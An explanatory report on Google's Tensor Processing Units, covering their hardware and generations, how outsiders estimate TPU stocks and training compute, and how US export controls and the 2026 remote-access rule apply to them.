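# Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) in compute estimates, export controls and compute governance

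## What a TPU is and how it reaches its users

A Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is a chip that Google designs specifically for the arithmetic of neural networks. Google has used TPUs in its own data centres since 2015 and rented them to cloud customers since 2018. In 2026 it began delivering them to other companies' data centres. TPUs are the largest family of advanced AI chips outside Nvidia's. They run Google's Gemini models and many of the Claude models made by Anthropic, one of Google's main competitors.

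In AI policy, "compute" means computing power, and can refer to a stock of chips or a number of operations performed. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and FLOP/s is the number of these per second. Governments and researchers have looked at applying rules to chips because advanced AI needs a great deal of compute and only a few companies can make the chips. Compute governance means overseeing AI by tracking, restricting or verifying the use of the chips it runs on. Its most developed legal tool so far is the export control, which requires a government licence to send certain goods, software or technology to certain foreign destinations or users.

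### The arithmetic and the hardware

A neural network turns its input, such as a sentence, into lists of numbers and passes them through many layers. Each output of a layer is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where the x's are the inputs and the w's are weights learned in training. Each output has its own weights, so a layer's weights form a table, or matrix. Computing these sums for a batch of inputs is matrix multiplication. A layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs has about 67 million weights. For every word fragment, it needs one multiplication and one addition per weight, or about 134 million FLOP. A large model has hundreds of such matrices and processes trillions of fragments in training.

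The TPU multiplies numbers in a systolic array, a grid of small multipliers in which each cell connects to its neighbours. This avoids most of the memory traffic of a processor that fetched two numbers, multiplied them and stored the result each time, which would spend most of its time and energy moving data. In the classic arrangement, the chip first loads one weight into each cell. Input numbers then enter at the left edge and move one cell to the right each clock cycle. Each cell multiplies the passing number by its weight, adds the product to a running sum from the cell above, and passes the new sum to the cell below. The sums that leave the bottom edge are the finished outputs. According to Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*, the chip reads the data once and passes it through thousands of arithmetic units without constantly returning to memory.

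The first TPU had a grid of 256 by 256 cells and a clock that ticked 700 million times per second. Each cell could do two operations per tick, so the chip could do at most about 92 trillion operations per second. It reached that speed only when every cell had work at every tick. The rated speeds of later chips are also maximums, and the share of the rated speed that a training run achieves is called its utilisation.

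Rated speed also depends on precision, the number of bits used to store each number. Multipliers for shorter numbers take up less silicon, and shorter numbers take less time to move, so halving the precision can roughly double the speed. The first TPU handled only 8-bit whole numbers, which were enough to run a trained model but too coarse to train one. In 2017, Google added its own 16-bit format, bfloat16 (BF16), with the second generation, and the chips became usable for training. Google added an 8-bit format with fractional parts (FP8) in 2025 and a 4-bit one (FP4) in 2026.

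The grid is only useful if numbers reach it fast enough, so the chip has high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory mounted right beside the processor. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*, the documentation for the seventh generation, lists 192 GiB of HBM per chip, with a bandwidth of 7,380 gigabytes per second. At its 8-bit speed of 4,614 trillion FLOP/s, the chip must perform about 625 operations on each byte it fetches to keep the whole grid busy. Training can do that because it uses each weight on a large batch of data at once. A chatbot that produces its answer one fragment at a time often cannot, and memory bandwidth then limits its speed. Google gave this as a reason for splitting its eighth generation into a training chip, the 8t, and a chip for inference (running a finished model for its users), the 8i. At Hot Chips, a yearly chip-design conference, the company said that inference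 needs more HBM per unit of compute, according to ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

No single chip can train a large model, so Google builds TPUs to work in groups called pods. Each Ironwood chip is linked directly to its nearest neighbours in three dimensions. Sixty-four chips form a cube, four to a side, and 144 cubes form a pod of 9,216 chips. Customers can rent part of a pod, called a slice. Optical switches between the cubes let Google change the wiring and route around broken parts. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, report that an 8t pod has 9,600 chips. They also describe a network that joins more than 134,000 of these chips, and software that can spread one training job over more than a million. The 8i is laid out differently, which cuts the longest path between two chips in a group of 1,024 from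 sixteen steps to seven.

Nvidia's competing product is the GPU, or graphics processing unit, a type of chip first built for drawing images. Its data-centre GPUs also contain matrix units, alongside thousands of general-purpose cores that can run many other kinds of program. The TPU has no graphics hardware and is less flexible, and it relies heavily on a compiler, a program that plans in advance how data will move through the chip. Nvidia is ahead on the performance of individual chips. Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks* lists 12,600 trillion FLOP/s at 4 bits for the 8t and 35,000 trillion for Nvidia's Vera Rubin R200. Google's advantage is that it can link more chips together. According to the same article, a single deployment of Nvidia's fast links can join at most 576 GPUs. Google uses and rents out both kinds of chip.

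### Six chips compared

The table gives the rated speed of recent TPUs in trillions of operations per second. The figures for the older chips come from Google's documentation, which includes the Ironwood page and Google Cloud's *TPU v4*, *TPU v5p* and *TPU v6e*. Those for the 8t and 8i come from Gupta and Mugazambi, except for the 8-bit speed of the 8i, which is the pod total of 11.6 million trillion FLOP/s at FP8 in heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* divided by the pod's 1,152 chips.

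| Chip | Announced | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4 | 2021 | 275 | 275 (INT8) | – | 1,200 |
| v5p | 2023 | 459 | 459 (FP8) | – | 2,765 |
| v6e (Trillium) | 2024 | 918 | 918 (FP8), 1,836 (INT8) | – | 1,638 |
| v7 (Ironwood) | 2025 | 2,307 | 4,614 (FP8) | – | 7,380 |
| 8t | 2026 | not published | not published | 12,600 | 6,528 |
| 8i | 2026 | not published | about 10,100 (FP8) | 10,100 | 8,601 |

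The 8-bit column is hard to use for adding up different chips. Trillium's 8-bit speed is 1,836 with whole numbers (INT8) but 918 with FP8, the same as its 16-bit speed. The v5p's 8-bit speed is also ambiguous, because secondary listings give 918 at INT8 but Google's current page omits that figure.

Compute figures for the newest chips need even more care. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Google's April 2026 announcement, Vahdat credits an 8t pod with nearly three times the compute of its predecessor, Ironwood. Dividing the new pod's 4-bit total (121 million trillion FLOP/s) by Ironwood's 8-bit total (42.5 million trillion) gives that ratio. Gupta and Mugazambi write that 4-bit arithmetic doubles the throughput of the 8t's matrix units. If they mean double the 8-bit rate, the new pod has about 1.4 times Ironwood's compute at 8 bits. The heise online figure suggests, oddly, that the 8i is as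 fast at 8 bits as at 4, which would make the inference chip faster than the training chip at 8-bit work.

The year a TPU was announced is also a poor guide to when it was first used. Google had the v4 in large-scale production from 2020, a year before announcing it, according to conference slides by its engineers Jouppi and Swing (2023). It announced the eighth generation before ordinary cloud customers could rent it. Vahdat promised general availability by the end of 2026, but in mid-November Google Cloud still listed the 8t and 8i as "coming soon", and Ironwood was the newest TPU available to those customers.

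### Who makes the chips

Google designs the TPU's architecture and writes the software, but it has no chip factory. Broadcom, an American chip company, turns the architecture into a physical layout that a factory can produce, and contributes some parts, such as the circuits that carry data on and off the chip at high speed. Broadcom also arranges production and packaging. The manufacturer is TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, including Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity* describes this division of labour and reports, citing an April 2026 securities filing, that Broadcom has committed to designing and supplying future TPUs through 2031.

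Broadcom held the design role alone from 2015. Tom's Hardware reports that the Taiwanese designer MediaTek joined in December 2025 and is understood to be handling the 8i, while Broadcom handles the 8t. The article cites a Bank of America analyst who thinks a second supplier could cut the cost per chip by up to 30 per cent. *Google unveils two new specialised AI chips* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Amin Vahdat, who runs Google's chip division, said in November 2026 that the company would widen its supplier base but did not specify whether MediaTek would be involved. TSMC makes the chips whichever company does the layout, and a shortage of production capacity or memory limits the supply of TPUs just as it limits the supply of GPUs.

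### From internal use to sale

Google began using the TPU in its data centres in 2015 but kept it secret until May 2016, when it announced the chip at its developer conference. In February 2018 it opened TPUs to outside users through its cloud service. Customers send programs and data over the network and pay for the time they use, while the chips stay in Google's data centres. Google did sell a much smaller chip, the Edge TPU, for cameras and other small devices, but not the data-centre chip. When the v4 came out in 2021, Data Center Dynamics' *Google unveils fourth generation TPU AI chip* still stated that Google did not sell its TPUs.

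TPU rental reached a new scale in October 2025, when Google and Anthropic announced an agreement covering up to one million TPUs. In *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services* (2025), Anthropic valued the agreement at tens of billions of dollars and expected it to provide well over a gigawatt of capacity in 2026. Google Cloud (2025) described the agreement as giving "access" to the chips, which suggests rental.

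The April 2026 extension is harder to classify because part of the capacity will come through Google's cloud and part as TPUs "supplied through Broadcom" (Google Cloud, 2026). Anthropic (2026) announced that the extension would add several gigawatts from 2027, under an agreement with both Google and Broadcom. Tom's Hardware reports that Broadcom put the amount at about 3.5 gigawatts in a filing and said it depends on Anthropic's continued commercial success. Most of the equipment will be in the United States. All these announcements after the first measure capacity in electric power, so the number of chips depends on how much power each future chip will draw. By November, Anthropic had also agreed to buy up to $150 billion worth of TPUs outright between 2028 and 2031, according to regulatory filings reported by Kitson.

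Sales to other customers had begun by then. In April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company would consider selling TPUs to AI laboratories, financial firms and users of high-performance computing. The first systems reached customers' data centres in the second quarter, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, booked a small amount of revenue from them, with more to come in 2027. Ghoshal (2026), in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*, notes that Alphabet did not name the buyers or disclose the terms.

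Meta, the owner of Facebook, may be one of the buyers. Tom's Hardware's *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* reported on 22 October 2026 that TPUs were serving AI models in production at Meta, and its headline described the chips as sold. Six months earlier, the same outlet had called Meta's contract a multi-year rental, with an estimated 500,000 to 800,000 chips by 2027 if testing went well. Meta could be renting some chips and buying others, but public sources do not establish who owns the TPUs it uses. Oracle is to offer TPUs through its own cloud from 2027. Google has also announced the 8tx, a version with hardware encryption for governments and regulated industries.

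Demand exceeds supply on all these routes. Kitson reports that customers have already reserved the entire existing stock. Pichai told investors in July 2026 that when supply is short, Google's first priority is "making sure we are allocating what we need to compete at ..." of AI development. He added that outside sales would grow with demand, as far as supply and the needs of Google's own models allow. He did not rank cloud customers against hardware buyers. Ghoshal writes that in practice Google keeps most of its TPUs, either to use itself or to rent out.

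Most TPUs go from the factory to Google's data centres and stay there, whereas most chip policy assumes that chips are sold, as Nvidia's are. Nvidia sells GPUs to server makers, cloud companies and AI developers. Each sale adds to its published revenue and gives the chip a new owner, often in another country, and a government can require a licence before the chip ships. A foreign customer who rents a TPU in the United States receives only the results of its work, not the chip. Google keeps physical control of the hardware and a billing record for each tenant, which Nvidia does not have for a GPU it has sold. The deliveries that began in 2026 put some TPUs in the hands of new owners, as Nvidia's sales do, but so far these are only a small part of the total.

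## How outsiders estimate TPU numbers and training compute

Google does not publish how many TPUs it owns. It sold no data-centre TPUs before 2026, so outsiders cannot estimate the number from sales revenue in its earlier accounts. But Google buys the chips from Broadcom, which reports its revenue every quarter. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, uses that revenue to estimate how many TPUs Google has received, and publishes its method and code.

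### From Broadcom's revenue to a number of chips

Broadcom took in almost exactly $20 billion from AI hardware in its 2025 financial year, which ended on 2 November. Some of this came from networking equipment, and Broadcom put custom AI chips at about 65 per cent of the total, or $13 billion. Roughly 90 per cent of that probably came from Google, which implies that Google spent about $12 billion on TPUs.

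Broadcom does not disclose Google's share. For 2024, Epoch AI calculated it by subtracting the roughly $987 million that Meta, the other main customer, reported spending with Broadcom, which left $7 to $7.5 billion for Google. The 90 per cent figure for 2025 comes from analysts' estimates. Google's total capital spending grew by about 75 per cent that year. If its TPU spending grew at the same rate, it reached $12 to $13 billion, which agrees well with the $12 billion figure. However, nobody outside the two companies knows whether TPU spending grew as fast as the total.

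Epoch AI next estimates the price of a chip. It starts with what a TPU costs to make, including the processor, the memory, the packaging that joins them, and smaller items such as the circuit board and testing. For Ironwood, the total is $4,600 to $5,500. Broadcom then adds its profit. Its gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs, is probably around 60 per cent and could be anywhere from 50 to 65. The price is the cost divided by one minus the margin, so a chip that costs $5,000 to make sells for $12,500 at a 60 per cent margin and $10,000 at 50 per cent. The median estimate for Ironwood is $12,000. Other published estimates range from $8,000 to $13,000. At $8,000, the same money would buy 50 per cent more chips than at $12,000.

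Estimating how many chips Google bought for $12 billion also requires knowing which chips they were. The table shows what the money would have bought if Google had spent it all on a single generation. It compares the results in H100 equivalents (H100e). A chip's H100e is its rated 8-bit speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. Ironwood is rated at 4,614 trillion, so each chip counts as 2.33 H100e.

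| Chip | Estimated price | Chips for $12 billion | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v5p | $6,000 | 2.0 million | 0.46 | 0.9 million |
| v6e (Trillium) | $4,100 | 2.9 million | 0.93 | 2.7 million |
| v7 (Ironwood) | $12,000 | 1.0 million | 2.33 | 2.3 million |

The number of chips and the amount of compute each vary by a factor of about three, and fewer chips can provide more compute. For example, switching the whole budget from v5p to Ironwood would halve the number of chips but more than double the compute.

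Google and Broadcom reveal little about the mix of TPU generations, so Epoch AI infers it from Google's release dates, industry reports and conversations with experts. It assumes that TPU production switches quickly from one generation to the next, whereas Nvidia makes old and new GPUs side by side for several quarters. On this basis, about four fifths of the 2025 money went on Trillium. The quarterly entries in Epoch AI's January 2026 data add up to about 2.35 million TPUs between January and early November 2025, or about 2.2 million H100e. Trillium accounts for 87 per cent of those TPUs.

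Estimates of total TPU compute depend heavily on the assumed mix of chip generations. That same month, Epoch AI revised its estimates after feedback from experts, assuming faster switches to new generations and slightly lower margins for Broadcom. Its estimate of total TPU compute rose by 36 per cent, while its estimate of the number of chips rose by only 5 per cent.

Because every input is uncertain, the last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each input from its plausible range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. The median result becomes the estimate, and the central 90 per cent of results form the confidence interval. The interval reflects only the uncertainty included in the model, so if all the experts are wrong about the mix in the same way, the true number can lie well outside it.

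### What an H100 equivalent leaves out

Researchers need a common unit because a count that treats a v5e and an Ironwood as one chip each is a poor measure of computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses 8-bit speed because AI companies now widely use 8-bit numbers to run and train models. It describes the H100e as an imperfect proxy, since chips differ in how much of their rated speed they reach in practice.

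Trillium's value in H100e depends on which 8-bit format is used for the comparison. The table's figure of 0.93 uses its speed with 8-bit integers. With FP8, a Trillium is half as fast and counts as 0.46 H100e, which lowers the total for TPUs from January to November 2025 from 2.2 million H100e to about 1.2 million. Comparing 16-bit speeds, as Epoch AI did in an estimate covering the period up to 2024, raises the value of older chips. A v4 counts as 0.28 of an H100 at 16 bits but half that at 8 bits because, unlike the H100, it has no faster 8-bit mode.

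The H100e unit doesn't account for memory. A Trillium counts as 0.93 H100e but has about half the H100's memory bandwidth (1,638 gigabytes per second, compared with 3,350). This difference matters most for inference. Epoch AI also lists differences in memory capacity and software stability, and considers the conversion most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck.

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li 2026) offers an alternative measure for running models, which combines rated speed with memory and communication between chips. By this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

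### How much compute Google has

At the end of 2025, Google's TPUs amounted to almost 4 million H100e, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). TPUs and Nvidia GPUs together gave Google about 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute and more than any other company. The total covers chips that suppliers have delivered, including those not yet installed.

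Some press reports mistook these figures for counts of physical chips. The technology site tbreak, citing the Financial Times, wrote that Google operated 3.8 million TPUs and 1.3 million GPUs, "roughly 5.1 million accelerators in total". Those figures are in H100 equivalents (H100e), and most TPUs made before Ironwood count as less than one H100e, so the number of physical TPUs is higher. Epoch AI's quarterly data add up to about 5.7 million TPUs delivered between late 2022 and early November 2025. The same mistake overstates the number of Nvidia's newest chips, since one B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e.

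Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, uses only part of this compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that it was using 1.58 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a range of 1.0 to 2.5 million. It puts OpenAI's use slightly higher, at 1.74 million, although OpenAI rents nearly all the hardware it uses.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains the DeepMind figure. It reduces Google's 5 million H100e to 3.4 million to allow for chips not yet running. Alphabet's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute served Google Cloud in 2025. DeepMind's models use some of that half, because Google Cloud sells access to Gemini. Epoch AI guesses that they use 35 per cent of it and 57 per cent of the other half, which Google uses internally. The average is 46 per cent, or about 1.6 million of the 3.4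 million H100e. Only the even split between Cloud and internal use comes from Google. The two guesses are the main reason the top of the range is two and a half times the bottom.

### Checking the estimates against disclosures

A disclosure by Amazon made it possible to check one outside estimate of this kind. Like Google, Amazon designs its own AI chip, Trainium, and mostly keeps the chips and rents them out. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. It used satellite data and company statements to estimate the number in two large data centres, then scaled up using a guess at those sites' share of the total. In a note in its data, Epoch AI said it was relatively confident that the total was above 2 million. In February, Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million, which meant the estimate was about 1.8 times the actual figure.

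The TPU estimate uses a better method, because it begins with revenue that Broadcom reported. Epoch AI's Nvidia estimate is a closer comparison, since it also divides revenue by price. Nvidia disclosed shipping 4 million Hopper-generation chips and 3 million Blackwell-generation chips by October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.5 million. Those errors are small, but the test was not entirely blind. When Epoch AI fixed a mistake in its code and the Hopper count came out above Nvidia's figure, it raised its assumed prices slightly, which lowered the count.

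Nvidia also tells investors roughly how its revenue divides between chip generations, and reporters regularly learn what its chips cost. For TPUs, outsiders have to infer both the mix of generations and the price. The error is therefore likely to be larger than for Nvidia, though there is no reason to expect it to be as large as for Amazon. Google has published no comparable figure that would show how large it is.

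In 2026 the method became harder to apply. In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Josh You estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, equivalent to 2 million H100s. That is twice the compute of the previous quarter and nearly as much as in the first ten months of 2025. But not all of these chips went to Google. According to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts that shipments of TPUs for Google, Ironwood TPUs for Anthropic and custom chips for OpenAI and Meta were all growing. The 90 per cent share from 2025 no longer holds now that Broadcom has several large customers. Epoch AI attributed every TPU to Google up to the end of 2025 and plans to revisit this now that other companies are buying them. Broadcom's revenue will also exclude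 any TPUs that Google obtains through MediaTek, its newer design partner.

### The compute of a single training run

Two laws depend on a different quantity, the number of operations used to train one model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The model's developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 applies to "frontier models", which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Both laws count an operation the same whether it runs on a TPU, a GPU or any other chip. They also don't adjust for precision, so a 4-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one, although it takes far less hardware.

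The size of a company's chip stock is weak evidence of whether a model exceeds these thresholds, because a laboratory divides its chips between many experiments, training runs and users. If DeepMind had used all of its estimated 1.58 million H100e for one training run, at 40 per cent of the rated 8-bit speed, the run would have passed 10²⁶ operations in less than a day.

There are two usual ways to estimate the compute of a run, and the European Commission's guidelines accept both. One starts from the hardware:

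compute = number of chips × seconds × rated speed × utilisation

The other starts from the model:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. Of the 6 operations, 2 are the multiplication and addition that each weight needs when the model processes a token. Training then works backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or 4 more operations per weight. Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, and for those models the formula counts only the weights in use.

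Google's 2022 language model PaLM is a good example because its developers published the figures for both methods. *PaLM* (Chowdhery et al., 2022) reports 540 billion parameters and 780 billion tokens. The model formula gives 6 × 540 billion × 780 billion, or 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of the later EU threshold.

The paper lists 6,144 TPU v4 chips used for 1,200 hours and 3,072 for 336 hours. That makes 8.4 million chip-hours, or about 30 billion chip-seconds. At the v4's rated speed of 275 trillion FLOP/s, the chips could have performed 8.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Multiplying by the paper's reported utilisation of 46.2 per cent gives 3.8 × 10²⁴, about 50 per cent more than the other method gives.

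Most of this gap comes from combining a utilisation figure for full-speed training with a chip-hour total for the whole run. The 46.2 per cent applies to periods when the chips processed 238,300 tokens per second. At that rate, 6,144 chips would take about 909 hours, or 5.6 million chip-hours, to process 780 billion tokens. The recorded 8.4 million chip-hours also include downtime and repeated steps. The repeats described in the paper explain little of the difference, because the team went back about 100 steps on some 20 occasions in a run of about 255,000 steps. The rest was probably downtime and slower work, for instance early on, when the chips handled smaller batches of text. Average utilisation over all the recorded hours was about 30 per cent.

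The paper also gives a second utilisation figure, 57.8 per cent, which includes calculations that the chips did twice to save memory. With that figure, the hardware method would give 4.8 × 10²⁴, almost double the result from the model formula. An outsider who knows the chips and the hours can easily overestimate the compute by using a published utilisation figure without checking what it includes.

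### What Google discloses now

Google no longer publishes enough for either calculation. Its 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 names the chip, the v5p, and describes training across several pods of 8,960 chips in more than one data centre. It does not give the number of pods, parameters or tokens, or the length of the run. The November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro names TPUs as the training hardware but gives no amounts.

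The Gemini 2.5 details do allow a rough calculation. At 40 per cent utilisation, one pod of v5p chips performs about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and needs 70 days to reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Two pods would need 35 days, so a leading model trained on several pods very probably passed it. Reaching 10²⁶ would take ten pods for 70 days, and the report does not show whether Google used that many for that long. Google can work this out from its own records, but a regulator or researcher without access to them cannot check. The problem goes beyond Google. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on the training compute of leading closed models are limited after early 2025.

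Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high. He wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

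## How US export controls apply to TPUs

US export controls classify a chip by its performance, regardless of who designs it or whether the designer sells it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces the controls, covers advanced AI chips under entry 3A090 of its control list. A note to the entry names tensor processing units, GPUs and several other types of processor as chips that can fall under it.

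TSMC makes TPUs in Taiwan, so a TPU can reach a data centre in Asia or Europe without entering the United States. US law still applies to it through the foreign direct product rule, which covers products made abroad with certain US technology, software or equipment. TSMC's advanced factories depend on US machines and design software. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule applies to advanced AI chips whatever country they are going to.

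### How the rules measure a chip

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform per second, in trillions. Each step counts as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed on the chip's data sheet. If a chip supports several precisions, the one that gives the highest TPP counts. Ironwood's TPP is 2,307 × 16 = 36,912 at 16 bits and 4,614 × 8 = 36,912 at 8 bits. The two match because the formula multiplies speed by bit length, so running twice as fast on numbers half as long leaves TPP unchanged. Trillium's value in H100 equivalents depends on the choice of 8-bit format, but its TPP is 14,688 at either its 16-bit speed or its faster 8-bit speed.

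The first version of 3A090, in October 2022, covered chips that scored at least 4,800 on an equivalent measure and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 with slower links. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the condition on link speed and added a second measure:

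performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The applicable area includes only processor silicon made with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors, which all leading-edge chips use, so a designer can't lower the density by adding cheap silicon from an older process. The main category, 3A090.a, covers data-centre chips with either a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. The density test prevents buyers from getting round the 4,800 limit with more small, efficient chips. A lower category, 3A090.b, covers data-centre chips with either a TPP of at least 2,400 but below 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6 but below 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2 but below 5.92.

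The TPU v4 fell below the 2022 limit, with a TPP of 275 × 16 = 4,400, but the 2023 rule covers it. Under that rule, a chip with this TPP belongs in 3A090.a if its performance density is at least 5.92, which means an applicable die area of 743 square millimetres or less. Google's engineers have put the v4's die at under 600 square millimetres, on a 7-nanometre process that uses non-planar transistors, which gives a density above 7.3. Google has not published its own classification of the chip. The later chips have a TPP above 4,800, so they are covered regardless of density.

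| Chip | TPP | Why 3A090.a covers it | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Within both January 2026 limits for China? | Chips needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4 | 4,400 | density above 5.92 | 1,200 | yes | 2,728 |
| v6e (Trillium) | 14,688 | TPP above 4,800 | 1,638 | yes | 817 |
| v7 (Ironwood) | 36,912 | TPP above 4,800 | 7,380 | no | 326 |
| 8t | at least 50,400 | TPP above 4,800 | 6,528 | no | at most 239 |

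The 8t figure is a minimum because Google has published only the chip's 4-bit speed. The last two columns apply to rules from 2026.

### Selling TPUs to China

Exporting a 3A090.a chip to China requires a licence, and until 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed it would refuse applications. In January, BIS (2026) relaxed this policy for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It now reviews applications for those chips case by case if the applicant meets a list of conditions. The rule gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS appears to have set the TPP limit just above it.

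Trillium would fall within the limits on both TPP and memory bandwidth. Its TPP is slightly below the H200's 15,832, and it has about a third of the H200's memory bandwidth. Ironwood and the 8t exceed both limits, though the 8t exceeds the bandwidth limit by only 28 gigabytes per second.

The other conditions suit a company that sells its chips better than one that keeps them. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that the easier review covers only exports from the United States, after testing by an independent US laboratory. A TPU made in Taiwan would have to be shipped to the United States first. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* says the total TPP of the exported chips is capped at half that of the chips shipped to customers in the United States for use there. Nvidia's large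 US sales give it a high cap. Google has put nearly all its Trillium chips in its own data centres, and if those don't count as shipments to customers, the cap would leave it very little to export.

A Chinese company cannot avoid the licence requirement by taking delivery in another country. The 2023 rule also covers companies headquartered in China when they operate elsewhere, and BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this includes their foreign subsidiaries, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). However, those subsidiaries could still rent the chips.

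### Why renting stayed legal

Export controls apply when an item moves to another country or changes hands there, and a Chinese company that rents TPUs in Oklahoma never receives the chips. BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network is not subject to the export regulations, and it repeated this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Those opinions, issued well before anyone trained large language models, left ordinary commercial rental open, though separate rules restrict the help cloud companies can give to weapons programmes and military intelligence.

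Supporters of extending the controls to rented chips argue that the controls exist to limit what Chinese developers can compute, and that it makes little difference who owns the hardware. Congressman Josh Gottheimer complained of adversaries "simply renting what they can't buy", as quoted in IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). A developer that trains a model on rented chips can download the weights and keep them after the contract ends.

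One argument for leaving rental open is that a cloud company keeps control of its chips and can cut off a customer within minutes, while nobody can recall a chip after a sale. Rental also brings money to US companies and gives Chinese developers less reason to invest in domestic chips. A ban would also be hard to enforce, because a customer can hide behind an intermediary in a third country.

The value of a cloud provider's control over the chips it rents out depends on the provider. Google has the access and billing records to act on a suspicion. A small data-centre company that bought Nvidia servers to rent to one large Chinese client has fewer resources and less incentive to do so. The argument about lost revenue is also weaker for TPUs at present, because customers have reserved Google's entire stock and another buyer would probably take any capacity a Chinese customer gave up.

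Congress has tried to settle the question with the Remote Access Security Act. It would let the Commerce Department control remote access under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so that BIS could require a licence to use a chip over a network, wherever the chip was. The House passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but it also needs the Senate's approval. In June, Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee on China, introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department.

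The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already tried a much broader approach in January 2025. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion Rule) would have extended chip licensing to the whole world, with exceptions for favoured countries and companies, and would have controlled the weights of some advanced models. Industry and allied governments protested. The new administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It formally withdrew the rule in November 2026, in the same document that introduced controls on rental.

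### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where other documents use "AI", because an executive order required agencies to replace the term. The new term doesn't affect which chips the rule covers. The agency's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

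The rule still regulates the movement of chips, but whether a licence is needed depends on who will use them remotely. A company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre will provide a significant amount of compute to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The same applies to customers whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is very likely, so a supplier cannot avoid the licence requirement by not asking. BIS will decide on applications case by case.

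"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, which a supplier calculates by multiplying each chip's TPP by the number of chips. Ironwood exceeds this threshold at 326 chips, which total 12,033,312 TPP, while 325 chips total 11,996,400. A Chinese customer could therefore rent up to five 64-chip cubes without triggering the rule. A full Ironwood pod of 9,216 chips has about 340 million TPP, 28 times the threshold.

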